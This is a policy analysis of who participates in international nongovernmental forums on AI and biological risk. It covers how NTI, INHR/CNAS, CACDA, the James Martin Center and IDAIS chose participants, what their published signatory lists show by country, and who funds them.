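# Who takes part in forums on AI and biological risk: Chinese, lower-income-country, open-science and skeptical participation

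## AI-related biological risk and the forums that discuss it

AIxBio is shorthand for the use of artificial intelligence in the life sciences. It covers beneficial work, such as designing vaccines or detecting outbreaks early, and capabilities that could help someone engineer or misuse a biological agent such as a virus or a toxin. Since 2023, nongovernmental organisations have convened international meetings on the risks, which have produced statements and advice to governments. Much of that advice is meant for every country, although each meeting drew participants from only some countries.

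These discussions involve two kinds of AI model. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has learned from broad data and can do many kinds of task. A biological model has learned mainly from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and is used for tasks in the life sciences. Evo 2 is a biological model that can predict and generate genetic sequences. It is also open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and nobody can recall them after release. Its developers left the sequences of known human viral pathogens out of the training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put pathogen data back in and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

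One fear is that AI models let less skilled people cause harm. A person without training could ask a chatbot to explain a method and to help when something goes wrong, support that once came mostly from colleagues or years of study. The other fear is that AI increases the worst harm a skilled actor could cause, for instance by helping to design a pathogen more transmissible or virulent than anything in nature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation in Washington, described both fears in its 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The signatories thought these more dangerous pathogens could become feasible "within the next few years" without adequate safeguards, though they called the timeline uncertain and acknowledged that building a virus from an AI design is not trivial.

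Scientists who met in London in April 2026 described the wider pool of possible attackers as a lowered floor and the greater damage an attack could do as a raised ceiling. The English text of their statement appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chatbots correspond only roughly to the floor and biological models to the ceiling. The London scientists warned that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little supervision, can help build new specialised biological models. If so, a general-purpose system could supply its user with a specialised biological model.

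Experts disagree on how large the risk is now. Much of the dispute is about how much uplift AI systems provide and how much success still depends on tacit knowledge. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that is very hard to pass on in writing.

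### What a nongovernmental forum can and cannot do

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no inspectorate or other system to verify that they comply. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates on 7 December 2026 that it also lacks a permanent body to assess new science and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

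States are slowly trying to fill some of these gaps. BWC meetings take place in Geneva and are open to every party and signatory, according to *BWC Meetings*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Delegations agree on text by consensus, one paragraph at a time. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a CBW Events bulletin by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes how a working group spent August 2026 sending disputes to small side meetings and marking agreed passages in green. The group finished with 93.5 per cent of its draft report in green or yellow and five working days left, in December. An Italian ambassador warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

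A single delegation can delay the others at BWC meetings. At one in 2023, Russia objected to a draft programme that gave nongovernmental organisations time to address delegates. Nearly 40 delegations spoke against Russia's objection, but the chair still suggested setting the programme aside for consultations, according to a report by the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Under the arrangements that UNODA circulated for 2025, nongovernmental organisations could register for public sessions, but only states make decisions.

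A nongovernmental forum works without that machinery. Its convener picks the subject, invites whom it likes and can publish once the people whose agreement it wants have agreed. NTI argues in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that nongovernmental organisations can also explain technical developments in terms diplomats can act on, and can broaden participation in the BWC, where many delegations have few staff. NTI is such an organisation and has an interest in the argument, though the staff shortage is real.

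Forums lack legal authority. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), calls for mandatory synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who those customers are. Only a government can make these checks mandatory. The people who sign such a statement cannot commit their own countries to it, let alone others, and ignoring it is not illegal.

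Government summits on AI fall between nongovernmental forums and treaty meetings. Ministers at a summit can speak for their states, which guests at a nongovernmental forum cannot do, but a summit declaration is normally a political promise without the legal force of a treaty. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 brought together governments, industry, civil society and researchers, and was the first in its series held in a developing economy (Keating, 2026, *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*).

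### Track II dialogues and the Chatham House Rule

Diplomats classify talks between countries by how official they are. In Track 1, governments talk to each other officially. In Track 1.5, officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity. In Track II, experts from different countries talk without officially representing their governments. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as a case that began in Track II and moved into official negotiation. The appeal of unofficial talks is their privacy. According to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace, participants usually know their government's position but need not defend it, so they can explore ideas that officials cannot or will not discuss. The institute's specialists add that these talks work best when they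 have some connection to official policy, for example through confidential briefings.

It is hard to establish how often that connection works. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, reviewed the research on dialogue and found that some of the evidence was dubious and that some aspects of effectiveness had no evidence at all. They also concentrated on entrenched conflicts between identity groups, which are very different from a technical discussion of AI models. Oslo is therefore weak evidence that an AIxBio dialogue would change policy. Among the main AIxBio forums, the one between NTI and CACDA is labelled Track II, while some others admit officials and so are closer to Track 1.5.

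Private meetings often run under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker, "nor that of any other participant". Read strictly, the last clause keeps the guest list private too, though people commonly remember the Rule as protecting only who said what. Organisers may therefore not publish a list because they promised ordinary confidentiality, and its absence need not mean that they had something to hide.

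### The main forums

Participants at NTI's first meeting on the subject remarked that no global platform existed for sharing good practice on AIxBio. Several forums have since appeared or taken the subject up:

- April 2024: the International AI-Bio Forum, which NTI now runs as the AIxBio Global Forum, met for the first time, online, to define its scope and first priorities.
- February 2025: the Spirit of Asilomar, which Rice University and two partners organised in California, marked 50 years since a famous conference on the safety of recombinant DNA and led to 27 texts, or "entreaties", on the governance of biotechnology.
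- December 2025: a dialogue run by INHR, a nongovernmental organisation with a base in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led to the 20 proposals in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025).
- February 2026: NTI and CACDA issued their joint statement, with seven calls to the international community, after US and Chinese experts met in Beijing the previous November.
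- April 2026: the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, held a meeting at Asilomar on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, from which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, drew seven principles.
- April 2026: the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that four prominent AI scientists started in October 2023, held its fifth meeting in London and issued the statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse that Tsinghua AIR reproduces.

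Only NTI's forum is devoted entirely to AIxBio. The INHR/CNAS dialogue deals mainly with the safety of military AI and added a working group on biology in May 2024. The London scientists treated cyberattacks as the more urgent threat, and the Spirit of Asilomar covered biotechnology broadly, from synthetic cells to engineered organisms in farmland. An organiser who needs retired generals or cybersecurity specialists for other topics has fewer seats for microbiologists, so the agenda may explain a gap in the guest list.

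### Levels of participation

Someone can "take part" in a forum in several ways. Suppose two institutes hold a forum on biological AI models. If Dr Sen, a microbiologist, flies in for two days and speaks once, she has attended. If the organisers then give her a seat in a group that meets throughout the year, she is a member. If she puts her name to a statement the group publishes, she has signed it, and if she also wrote the paragraphs on laboratory training, she helped draft it. If she and her university chose the topic, date and guests together with the two institutes, they co-convened the forum. Influence tends to rise with each role, because each brings her closer to deciding the wording and, as a co-convener, what the meeting is about.

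A published list seldom records more than one of these steps. Dr Sen's name among the signatories would show that she accepted the text, but not whether she changed any of it or whether her university agreed.

Some participants are hard to place on the scale. Members of the INHR/CNAS working group took part as individuals, and 14 organisations, including INHR, later endorsed the recommendations. CNAS experts helped draft the document, which places CNAS high on the scale, but CNAS is not among the endorsers because its policy is not to endorse anything as an institution. INHR adds that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants.

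A meeting's size can also overstate how many people backed the texts it produced. More than 100 experts deliberated at the James Martin Center's meeting, but the conference secretariat adopted the principles, according to Berke and colleagues. At the Spirit of Asilomar, an entreaty needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About 300 people attended, so a text could go out under the meeting's name with the backing of only a tenth of them.

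### Why composition might matter

Accuracy is the most practical reason to care who takes part, since no single profession can judge the risk alone. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may notice a new capability first, but that specialists in weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates a concrete danger. A researcher who doubts the risk may also improve the assessment by questioning an assumption that everyone else shares. The head of a laboratory in a lower-income country (one that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, excluding China, which is treated separately) may know whether a proposed check could work with local staff and equipment. However, adding participants does not guarantee that a forum gains knowledge, because a large and varied group can also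 reach agreement by deleting whatever anyone disputes, which produces a more widely accepted but less informative text.

Legitimacy depends on whether people outside a forum have reason to accept advice that affects them. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists agreed a statement that became the blueprint for US rules on recombinant DNA research. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* reports that many people praised them for regulating themselves responsibly, while others felt that they had shut out the wider public. The complaint returned in 2025, when an open statement challenged the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions that the anniversary meeting might reach, according to *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) from GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops. The statement came out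 while the meeting was still running, so its signatories were objecting to who would decide, not to any decision. The organisers had gathered people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, but wide attendance did not answer critics who rejected scientific self-regulation as such.

Managed access means giving a tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It can keep a dangerous model from a malicious user, but it can also shut out an honest scientist whose institution the checkers don't know. BWC delegations have a similar disagreement. NTI reported that in August 2026 some gave priority to access to materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others defended the right to restrict transfers. A forum that includes only one of these camps is less well placed to give advice on access.

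The remaining reason is compliance, since safeguards work only where people apply them. Screening by DNA suppliers in one country does little about suppliers elsewhere, and people can send an open-weight model abroad as easily as any other file. People who helped write a recommendation may be more willing to promote it at home, and a government may be more receptive to a text that its own experts signed. Both effects are plausible, but Fisher and colleagues' caution about the evidence on dialogues applies to them too.

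Seeking compliance and seeking legitimacy can also lead a convener to invite different countries. A convener who cared only about compliance might invite the few countries that build the strongest models; the London statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, and a co-author have argued that the BWC's mechanisms for updating itself no longer work, and that countries committed to reducing the risk should therefore pursue "minilateral" strategies. Participants at NTI's first meeting wanted to include countries without advanced AI. One said that the risks of AI "will come for free", whereas the benefits will take investment.

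## How organisers choose participants, and what the published lists show

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum is the easiest of the main forums to trace, because NTI has published something about almost every stage since 2023. NTI has handled the invitations throughout, with advice from experts it has mostly not named. For some meetings it gives a head count, and for others it lists a few countries or companies. Only the member list and the 2025 statement name individuals.

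### From a report to a forum

The forum began as a recommendation in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, in which Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity experts would develop safeguards for AI models. The five authors, three of whom held posts at NTI, had interviewed more than 30 people and named 27 of them. Eighteen of those named worked for institutions in the United States, eight in the United Kingdom, one in Germany and none in China or a lower-income country.

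Many interviewees saw the problem themselves and said the work needed people from Africa and Asia as well as Europe and North America. The paper outlined the forum's membership by profession, with AI developers from companies and universities and biosecurity experts from government and civil society, but set no regional targets.

On 11 January 2024 NTI gathered specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and international security policy to plan the forum. NTI said afterwards that it would keep working with experts to define the forum's structure and "identify key participants". It did not publish who attended this meeting or how many people did, although these advisers may have had more say over the forum's membership than most of its later members.

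The first full meeting, that April, drew more than 25 people. NTI said they included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI had therefore brought in experts from China and two lower-income countries within six months of a report whose named interviewees all worked in three rich countries. It did not say how many people came from each country.

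In June more than 25 experts met in Cambridge, England, at NTI's annual biosecurity meeting, where NTI presented a white paper on how to structure the forum, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024). In it, NTI complained that a handful of mostly Western countries had led AI governance, and promised to take account of views from the global north and south, including differences in how people perceive the risk.

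NTI compared seven existing bodies and recommended that the forum at first work like the World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders together, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation that develops biosecurity tools and standards. Both can move faster than a UN agency, and NTI wanted to balance regional representation against the need to stay "action-oriented and agile".

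The white paper also contains the closest thing to a published admission rule, which is that membership of the forum's working groups should depend on interest and on the ability to contribute substantively to "risk-reduction solutions". This test is sensible for a group meant to build tools, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever applies it, and a researcher who thinks a particular risk needs no solution would find it harder to pass. There is no public sign that NTI has excluded anyone on this ground, but the names of people it considered and did not invite are not public.

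Two working groups met online that autumn. The first, on 25 September, discussed safeguards for biodesign tools, software that specialists use to design proteins and other biological systems. The second, on 17 October, covered tracking new capabilities, assessing risk and evaluating models. Teran, then a consultant to NTI, reported that more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part across the two sessions. One of them praised the group's knowledge of neighbouring fields such as synthesis screening and laboratory automation. This range of professions is useful, but an outsider can't infer from it how varied the participants' countries or opinions were.

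Of the 50, NTI named only Teran, who wrote the account. The working groups pass their results to the full forum for discussion, so people whose names are not public may do much of the early work. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a newer working group, on evaluation methods, has a policy of not publishing its members' names, and NTI speaks to prospective participants before deciding whether they fit.

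### Counting the names

The forum has more than 25 members. Nineteen are listed on its web page, NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, as those who "wished to highlight their participation". The 2025 statement has a longer list of signatories, and NTI invites anyone interested in signing to send an email. The web page therefore lists only people whom NTI selected and who were willing to be named publicly, while signing the statement depends more on hearing about it and agreeing with it.

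The table assigns each person to the country where their listed institution is based, regardless of nationality. A Nigerian scientist at a university in Boston, for example, would count for the United States. People listed with an international organisation count for the country of its headquarters, and people listed with a former public office count for the country where they held it.

| Base of institution | Named interviewees, 2023 report | Named forum members | Signatories, July 2025 | Signatories, July 2026 |
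|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| China | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lower-income countries | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Other high-income countries | 9 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| No institution given | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **27** | **19** | **40** | **43** |

The figure for lower-income countries is the least certain. Five of the eight signatories are easy to place, with three at Nigerian institutions and two at Indian ones. The other three belong to small organisations whose country the list does not give. The table counts ArgIQ as Argentine, the Tech Governance Project as Nigerian and 4NBIO as Indian, which makes four Nigerian signatories, three Indian and one Argentine. If all three placements were wrong, the total would fall to five. The placements of two of the seven members, those from ArgIQ and the Tech Governance Project, are uncertain for the same reason.

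Two of the 20 US signatories are also arguable. Steph Guerra is listed as a former White House official, and Chris Isaac works for iGEM, which runs an international synthetic biology competition. Without them, the count is 18. INHR lists Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, under both China and Singapore; it is counted as Chinese in the table.

The list changed little in its first year. NTI's July 2025 version had 40 names under the heading "Signatories include", which allows for signatories who aren't listed. By July 2026 nobody had left and NTI had added three people: Sigrid Bratlie of Langsikt in Norway, Santanu Dasgupta of 4NBIO and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An open invitation to sign had therefore barely changed the balance between countries, perhaps because few people outside the original group knew of it.

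Judging by the published names, the forum looks more international than the statement associated with it. American institutions account for nearly half the statement's signatories (20 of 43) but only three of the forum's 19 named members. Lower-income countries account for about a fifth of the signatories and more than a third of the named members.

At least seven of the "more than 25" members are unnamed, and they could change that picture. If all seven worked in the United States, the American total would rise from three to ten and become the largest group, and the share from lower-income countries would drop from 37 to 27 per cent. Such a skew is quite possible, because a scientist at a small institute may gain more from a public link to an international forum than an official or company employee, who may also need permission to be listed. Ryan Ritterson, one of the two named members without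 an affiliation, worked for the American consultancy Gryphon Scientific when Carter and colleagues interviewed him in 2023.

Of the 19 named members, 13 signed the statement. The six who did not include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Sella Nevo of the American research organisation RAND, and Lobna Ben Khelifa of Applied Science University in Jordan. Either disagreement or an employer's rules could explain a missing signature. The other 30 of the 43 signatories are not named members, though some may be unnamed ones. The signatories therefore cannot be treated as the forum's membership, or the statement as its unanimous view.

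The lists also give some idea of how far NTI reached beyond people it already knew. Eight of the 43 signatories had written the 2023 report or been interviewed for it. At least six had worked for NTI as staff or consultants, and all six are among the 20 Americans. The signatories from China and lower-income countries were therefore mostly new to NTI's network, while the Americans included much of its core.

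A similar overlap appears between forums. Of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations in December 2025, six also have someone among NTI's named members or signatories: Concordia AI, IBBIS, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the United Services Institution of India. Adding up participation across forums would therefore count some institutions twice. The field is small, and a convener looking for a Chinese biosecurity centre or an Indian defence institute may have few to choose from.

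### Who pays for the forums

NTI does not name a funder on the forum's web page. In the white paper, NTI expected money from philanthropies or governments and said the forum should be open about its finances. NTI planned for the forum to become an independent body with its own staff within two to three years, between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In August 2026 NTI was still convening the forum's newest working group, so readers who want to know who pays for the forum have to look at NTI's own funders.

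Carter and colleagues thanked Fidelity Charitable in the 2023 report. Donors distribute money through this American charity, often anonymously, so readers cannot tell from the acknowledgement who chose to support the work.

The better-documented supporter is Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* lists grants to NTI's biosecurity programme of $6 million over three years in 2017, $500,000 in 2020, $1.25 million in 2021 and about $7.8 million in 2023. NTI announced a further $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, bringing the total to roughly $17.5 million. The 2023 grant was to last three years, which covers the period in which NTI set up the forum, but its stated purpose was to reduce catastrophic biological risks in general. It is therefore evidence that Open Philanthropy supported the programme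 that runs the forum, but doesn't establish who paid for the forum itself.

People have also moved between the two organisations. Jaime Yassif investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, where she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants. She later joined NTI to run projects that the $1.9 million grant paid for, became NTI's vice president for biology, and co-wrote the report that proposed the forum. Such moves mean that the funder and the convener shared an outlook before anyone drew up a guest list, though they are unremarkable in a field this small.

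Claire Qureshi, chief executive and co-founder of the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio, is a named member of NTI's forum and signed the statement. The fund's near-term emphasis is on risks where new technology meets biology, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*. Sentinel Bio also endorsed INHR's recommendations and was a founding signatory of a 2024 agreement among funders to build biosecurity into research grants, described in NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*. This doesn't establish that Sentinel Bio pays for the forum, but it does mean that some members discuss priorities with someone who could fund their next project, which might make them slower to call those priorities mistaken.

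INHR is more open about its support. It says money from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, enabled the wider dialogue on AI and the military and so made its recommendations possible. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists NTI's biology programme as a grantee, so the two conveners share at least one funder.

OpenAI recently became one of NTI's backers. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses, including an NTI plan for sharing information on AIxBio risks across borders, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each if OpenAI divided it equally, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. NTI's share is not public, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.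 The grant is for a separate project and came two years after the forum began, so it cannot explain the forum's original membership.

AI companies already take part in the forum and would be subject to any rules it helped bring about. A few of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed in 2023 said that compulsory safeguards might serve the commercial interests of the largest developers of language models, because smaller companies and university laboratories would find them harder to meet. OpenAI says it funds independent organisations partly so that they can challenge its assumptions.

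### Do funders narrow the range of views?

The worry is that a few philanthropies with similar beliefs can set a small field's agenda without ever vetoing a guest. If they mainly fund work on global catastrophes, researchers have a reason to move towards that subject, and the institutes that study it grow and become the obvious ones to invite. Someone who thinks laboratory accidents or ordinary outbreaks deserve more attention may then lack a funded post that would let them attend. Even a convener who chooses the most suitable people available could end up with a narrow group.

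Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2017 grant partly supports this account. It wanted to fund people and organisations that it found credible and "that share some of our biosecurity priorities", and it valued NTI's apparent openness to work on preventing global catastrophes. Its money has since reached several other participants. SecureBio, which gives technical advice to the forum's group on evaluation methods, received $4 million in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — General Support*). Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists 2024 grants of $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, which endorsed INHR's text, and $900,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, whose Jacob Swett signed NTI's statement (Good Ventures, *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*).

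Some details of the same 2017 grant count against the worry. Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus on global catastrophes and funded it anyway. It set aside $750,000 for ideas that NTI would develop later. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China, so the grant may have widened participation. A funder that believes governments neglect rare disasters can also argue that it is adding a missing view to the debate.

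NTI addressed the worry in the white paper, before anyone raised it about this forum in particular. It wrote that NTI or any later leadership "should take steps to insulate" the forum from undue influence by any one organisation or government, but did not specify the steps. Publishing a conflict-of-interest policy and a list of the forum's donors would be two such steps.

Funders chose organisations partly for shared priorities, and those organisations are prominent on the lists, but no public evidence shows a funder adding or removing a participant. Comparing NTI's forum with INHR's does little to show whether funders influenced selection, because Founders Pledge has supported both conveners. The signatory list is an especially poor measure of how wide the discussion was, since everyone on it agreed to the same text. A better test of funders' influence would be to check whether, among the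 people NTI considered, those funded by its own donors were more likely to be invited.

### Invitation and nomination

Governments nominated the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI led by Yoshua Bengio, who also signed NTI's statement. Because each participating government fills its own seat, a scientist in Nairobi or Jakarta can take part even if the organisers have never heard of them. The government that nominated them also has some reason to read the report.

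NTI considered something similar for the long term. The white paper describes the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport. All 193 member countries can attend its assembly, which elects a smaller council that includes the states most important to aviation. NTI thought a similar division might balance broad representation with the experience of the countries where AI development is concentrated. The drawback is that the agency takes about two years to produce a standard.

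Nomination by governments would help some absent groups more than others. Governments can put forward Chinese institutions and scientists from lower-income countries as national representatives, but open-science advocates and researchers who doubt the size of the risk have no government to nominate them in that capacity. A government might even pass over a scientist who criticises its policy. A private convener can invite that person, but can also leave them out without anyone outside knowing.

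INHR's dialogue falls between the two methods. Retired generals, diplomats and other experts from 13 countries, including Russia, take part. INHR describes the dialogue as open to more "member states", but the members of its biology working group served as individuals. In 2025 the group met other specialists at a UN-backed AI summit and at the BWC in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Consulting widely is cheaper at events people already attend, though INHR does not list whom it met.

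### The April 2026 meeting at Asilomar

The largest recent meeting, the James Martin Center's two-day event, drew more than 100 experts. Herzog and colleagues mention participants from universities, think tanks, research institutions, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry. No attendee list appears to be public, which makes the meeting one of the hardest to assess.

That account shows little more than that participants came from a range of sectors. It gives no names or numbers by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese institution took part, how many people came from lower-income countries, or how many AI companies were represented. They also cannot tell how many open-science advocates or skeptics attended, if any. The five authors, who write from the organisers' side, single out the AI industry's presence as crucial and make no similar claim about any region.

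The gap matters more than it would for a single private workshop because the organisers used the meeting to launch a continuing "Asilomar Process". They want a standing forum in which AI developers and security experts jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Publishing a list of institutions, with their consent and without attributing remarks, would show outsiders who has a place in that process from the start.

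## Which Chinese institutions took part, and on what terms

The James Martin Center has not said publicly whether anyone from China attended its meeting at Asilomar. More is known about who took part in the other recent texts, and the same few Chinese names recur. Chinese scientists co-founded the series that met in London, a Chinese association co-chaired the dialogue in Beijing, and four Chinese organisations endorsed INHR's recommendations. Concordia AI now also convenes a working group with NTI. Chinese AI developers, DNA manufacturers, disease-control bodies and military institutions are much harder to find in the record.

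### Ties to the state

Chinese institutions are hard to classify as either governmental or nongovernmental. Tsinghua and Tianjin are public universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is the national academy, and even a nominally private association answers to a supervising agency. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* describes a similar mixture in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Some of its member institutions are under ministries, and all are subject to state supervision. Supervision probably limits what an institution will sign, but it doesn't mean that an official approved each signature.

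| Participant | Relation to the Chinese state | Documented part in the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy; Weiwen Zhang | Part of a public university | Centre endorsed INHR's text; Zhang signed NTI's statement |
| Concordia AI; Brian Tse | Private organisation with a seat in a national standards group | Endorsed INHR's text; Tse signed NTI's statement; co-convenes NTI's evaluation working group |
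| CACDA; Dai Huaicheng | Association under the foreign ministry's supervision | Co-convened the Beijing dialogue; Dai co-chaired it and signed the joint statement |
| Horizon Insights Center | Not stated in INHR's text | Endorsed INHR's text |
| Photosynthesis and Environment Laboratory, CAS | Laboratory within the national academy | Endorsed INHR's text |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at a public university (Tsinghua) | Co-founded IDAIS; signed the London statement and NTI's |
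| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor at a public university (Tsinghua) | Co-founded IDAIS; signed the London statement |
| Yi Zeng | Researcher at the national academy | Signed NTI's statement and the first three IDAIS statements |

Concordia AI is the hardest institution to classify. It is not a government body, but it contributed the section on bioethics and biosecurity to a volume on AI in science that CAS organised. In spring 2026 it also joined the AI safety working group of TC260, one of China's most important standards bodies for AI, according to its own *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the working group's chair directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and that one vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. NTI therefore has a partner that hears what Chinese standard-setters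 are discussing but also has good reason to keep good relations with them.

Yi Zeng, who directs a CAS centre on AI ethics and has served on a UN advisory body, is also close to officials. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report on AI safety for a conference organised by China's main AI regulator. The report drew on about 40 experts and named biological misuse among the dangers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from "low" to "medium".

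Four people at Chinese institutions signed NTI's statement. Zeng, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang specialise in AI, and only Weiwen Zhang works at a centre for biosafety. NTI lists affiliations for identification only, so Yao's signature doesn't commit Tsinghua and Zeng's doesn't commit CAS. INHR's endorsers are organisations, so the Tianjin centre's endorsement is a firmer commitment than its director's signature. The CAS endorsement comes from one laboratory that studies photosynthesis and does not bind the academy. INHR's text covers harm to plants and animals as well as people, which helps explain why a plant laboratory endorsed it.

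### The Tianjin guidelines

Tianjin University worked on international biosecurity before AI became the subject. Its biosafety centre worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, which they finished in 2021. The guidelines are ten voluntary principles that a university, company or academy can adapt when it writes rules for its own researchers, on matters such as training, managing the risks of an experiment and publishing results. The project grew out of a model code that China had proposed to BWC members, and the centre helped turn that proposal into something scientists elsewhere could accept.

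INHR cites the guidelines as "a useful example and precedent" for preventing misuse without hindering beneficial research. The partnership behind them continued in AIxBio, where the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres both endorsed INHR's text, and Weiwen Zhang and Tom Inglesby, who heads the Johns Hopkins centre, signed NTI's statement. No organiser has publicly explained why it chose the Tianjin centre, but the repeated invitations are more likely to reflect its experience of negotiating a completed text with Americans than any particular strength in AI.

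The precedent applies only partly to AI models. A university can reach the scientists who are expected to follow a code of responsible conduct, but companies are mostly responsible for AI safeguards, and Tianjin University has no authority over those companies.

### How INHR, CACDA and the London scientists made their texts

The INHR/CNAS dialogue set up its biology working group in May 2024, with sessions in Thailand, the United States and online. INHR lists the 13 countries whose experts take part in the wider dialogue but does not name the experts, so the number of Chinese members is not public. It says that its own experts developed the recommendations, that CNAS experts took part in the drafting, and that other members provided "input". Both organisations credited with the writing have American roots, since INHR's parent body is registered in the United States.

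INHR says it consulted the organisations on its list, so the Chinese endorsers did more than sign but less than draft. They were also well represented, making up four of the 14 endorsers, as many as the Americans if INHR itself counts as American. On NTI's statement, the Americans outnumber the Chinese by 20 to four.

INHR later issued a version with 15 endorsers. The new list omitted St Petersburg State University, without explanation, and added Pour Demain, which INHR places in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, which it places in Hong Kong. All four mainland Chinese endorsers remained. The 20 recommendations did not change in substance.

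CACDA had a much stronger position in Beijing. It convened the November 2025 dialogue with NTI, and its secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, co-chaired the talks with Jaime Yassif of NTI. NTI describes the participants as American and Chinese experts from academia, industry and nongovernmental organisations, and says the talks built on earlier exchanges. It names only the co-chairs, who were also the only signatories of the joint statement the following February.

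Dai, one of the statement's two signatories, is the only Chinese participant it names. The statement reports "significant agreement" between the two sides on the nature of the risks, but only Dai and Yassif have publicly endorsed that claim. Two signatures are much easier to collect than 40, and the other participants never had to say in public whether they agreed.

The foreign ministry supervises CACDA, so the association is unlikely to sign something the ministry opposes. Dai's signature is some evidence that Chinese officials could accept the text, but not that they promised to act on it. NTI and CACDA do not describe CACDA's link to the ministry in their statement, so a foreign reader could easily mistake CACDA for a Chinese equivalent of NTI.

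In London, by contrast, no Chinese institution was among the hosts. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that supports IDAIS, and a University of Oxford institute ran the meeting at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. At the previous IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai in 2025, the forum's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese influence in London came through Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the four scientists who founded the series. A month before the meeting, the forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua for talks with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

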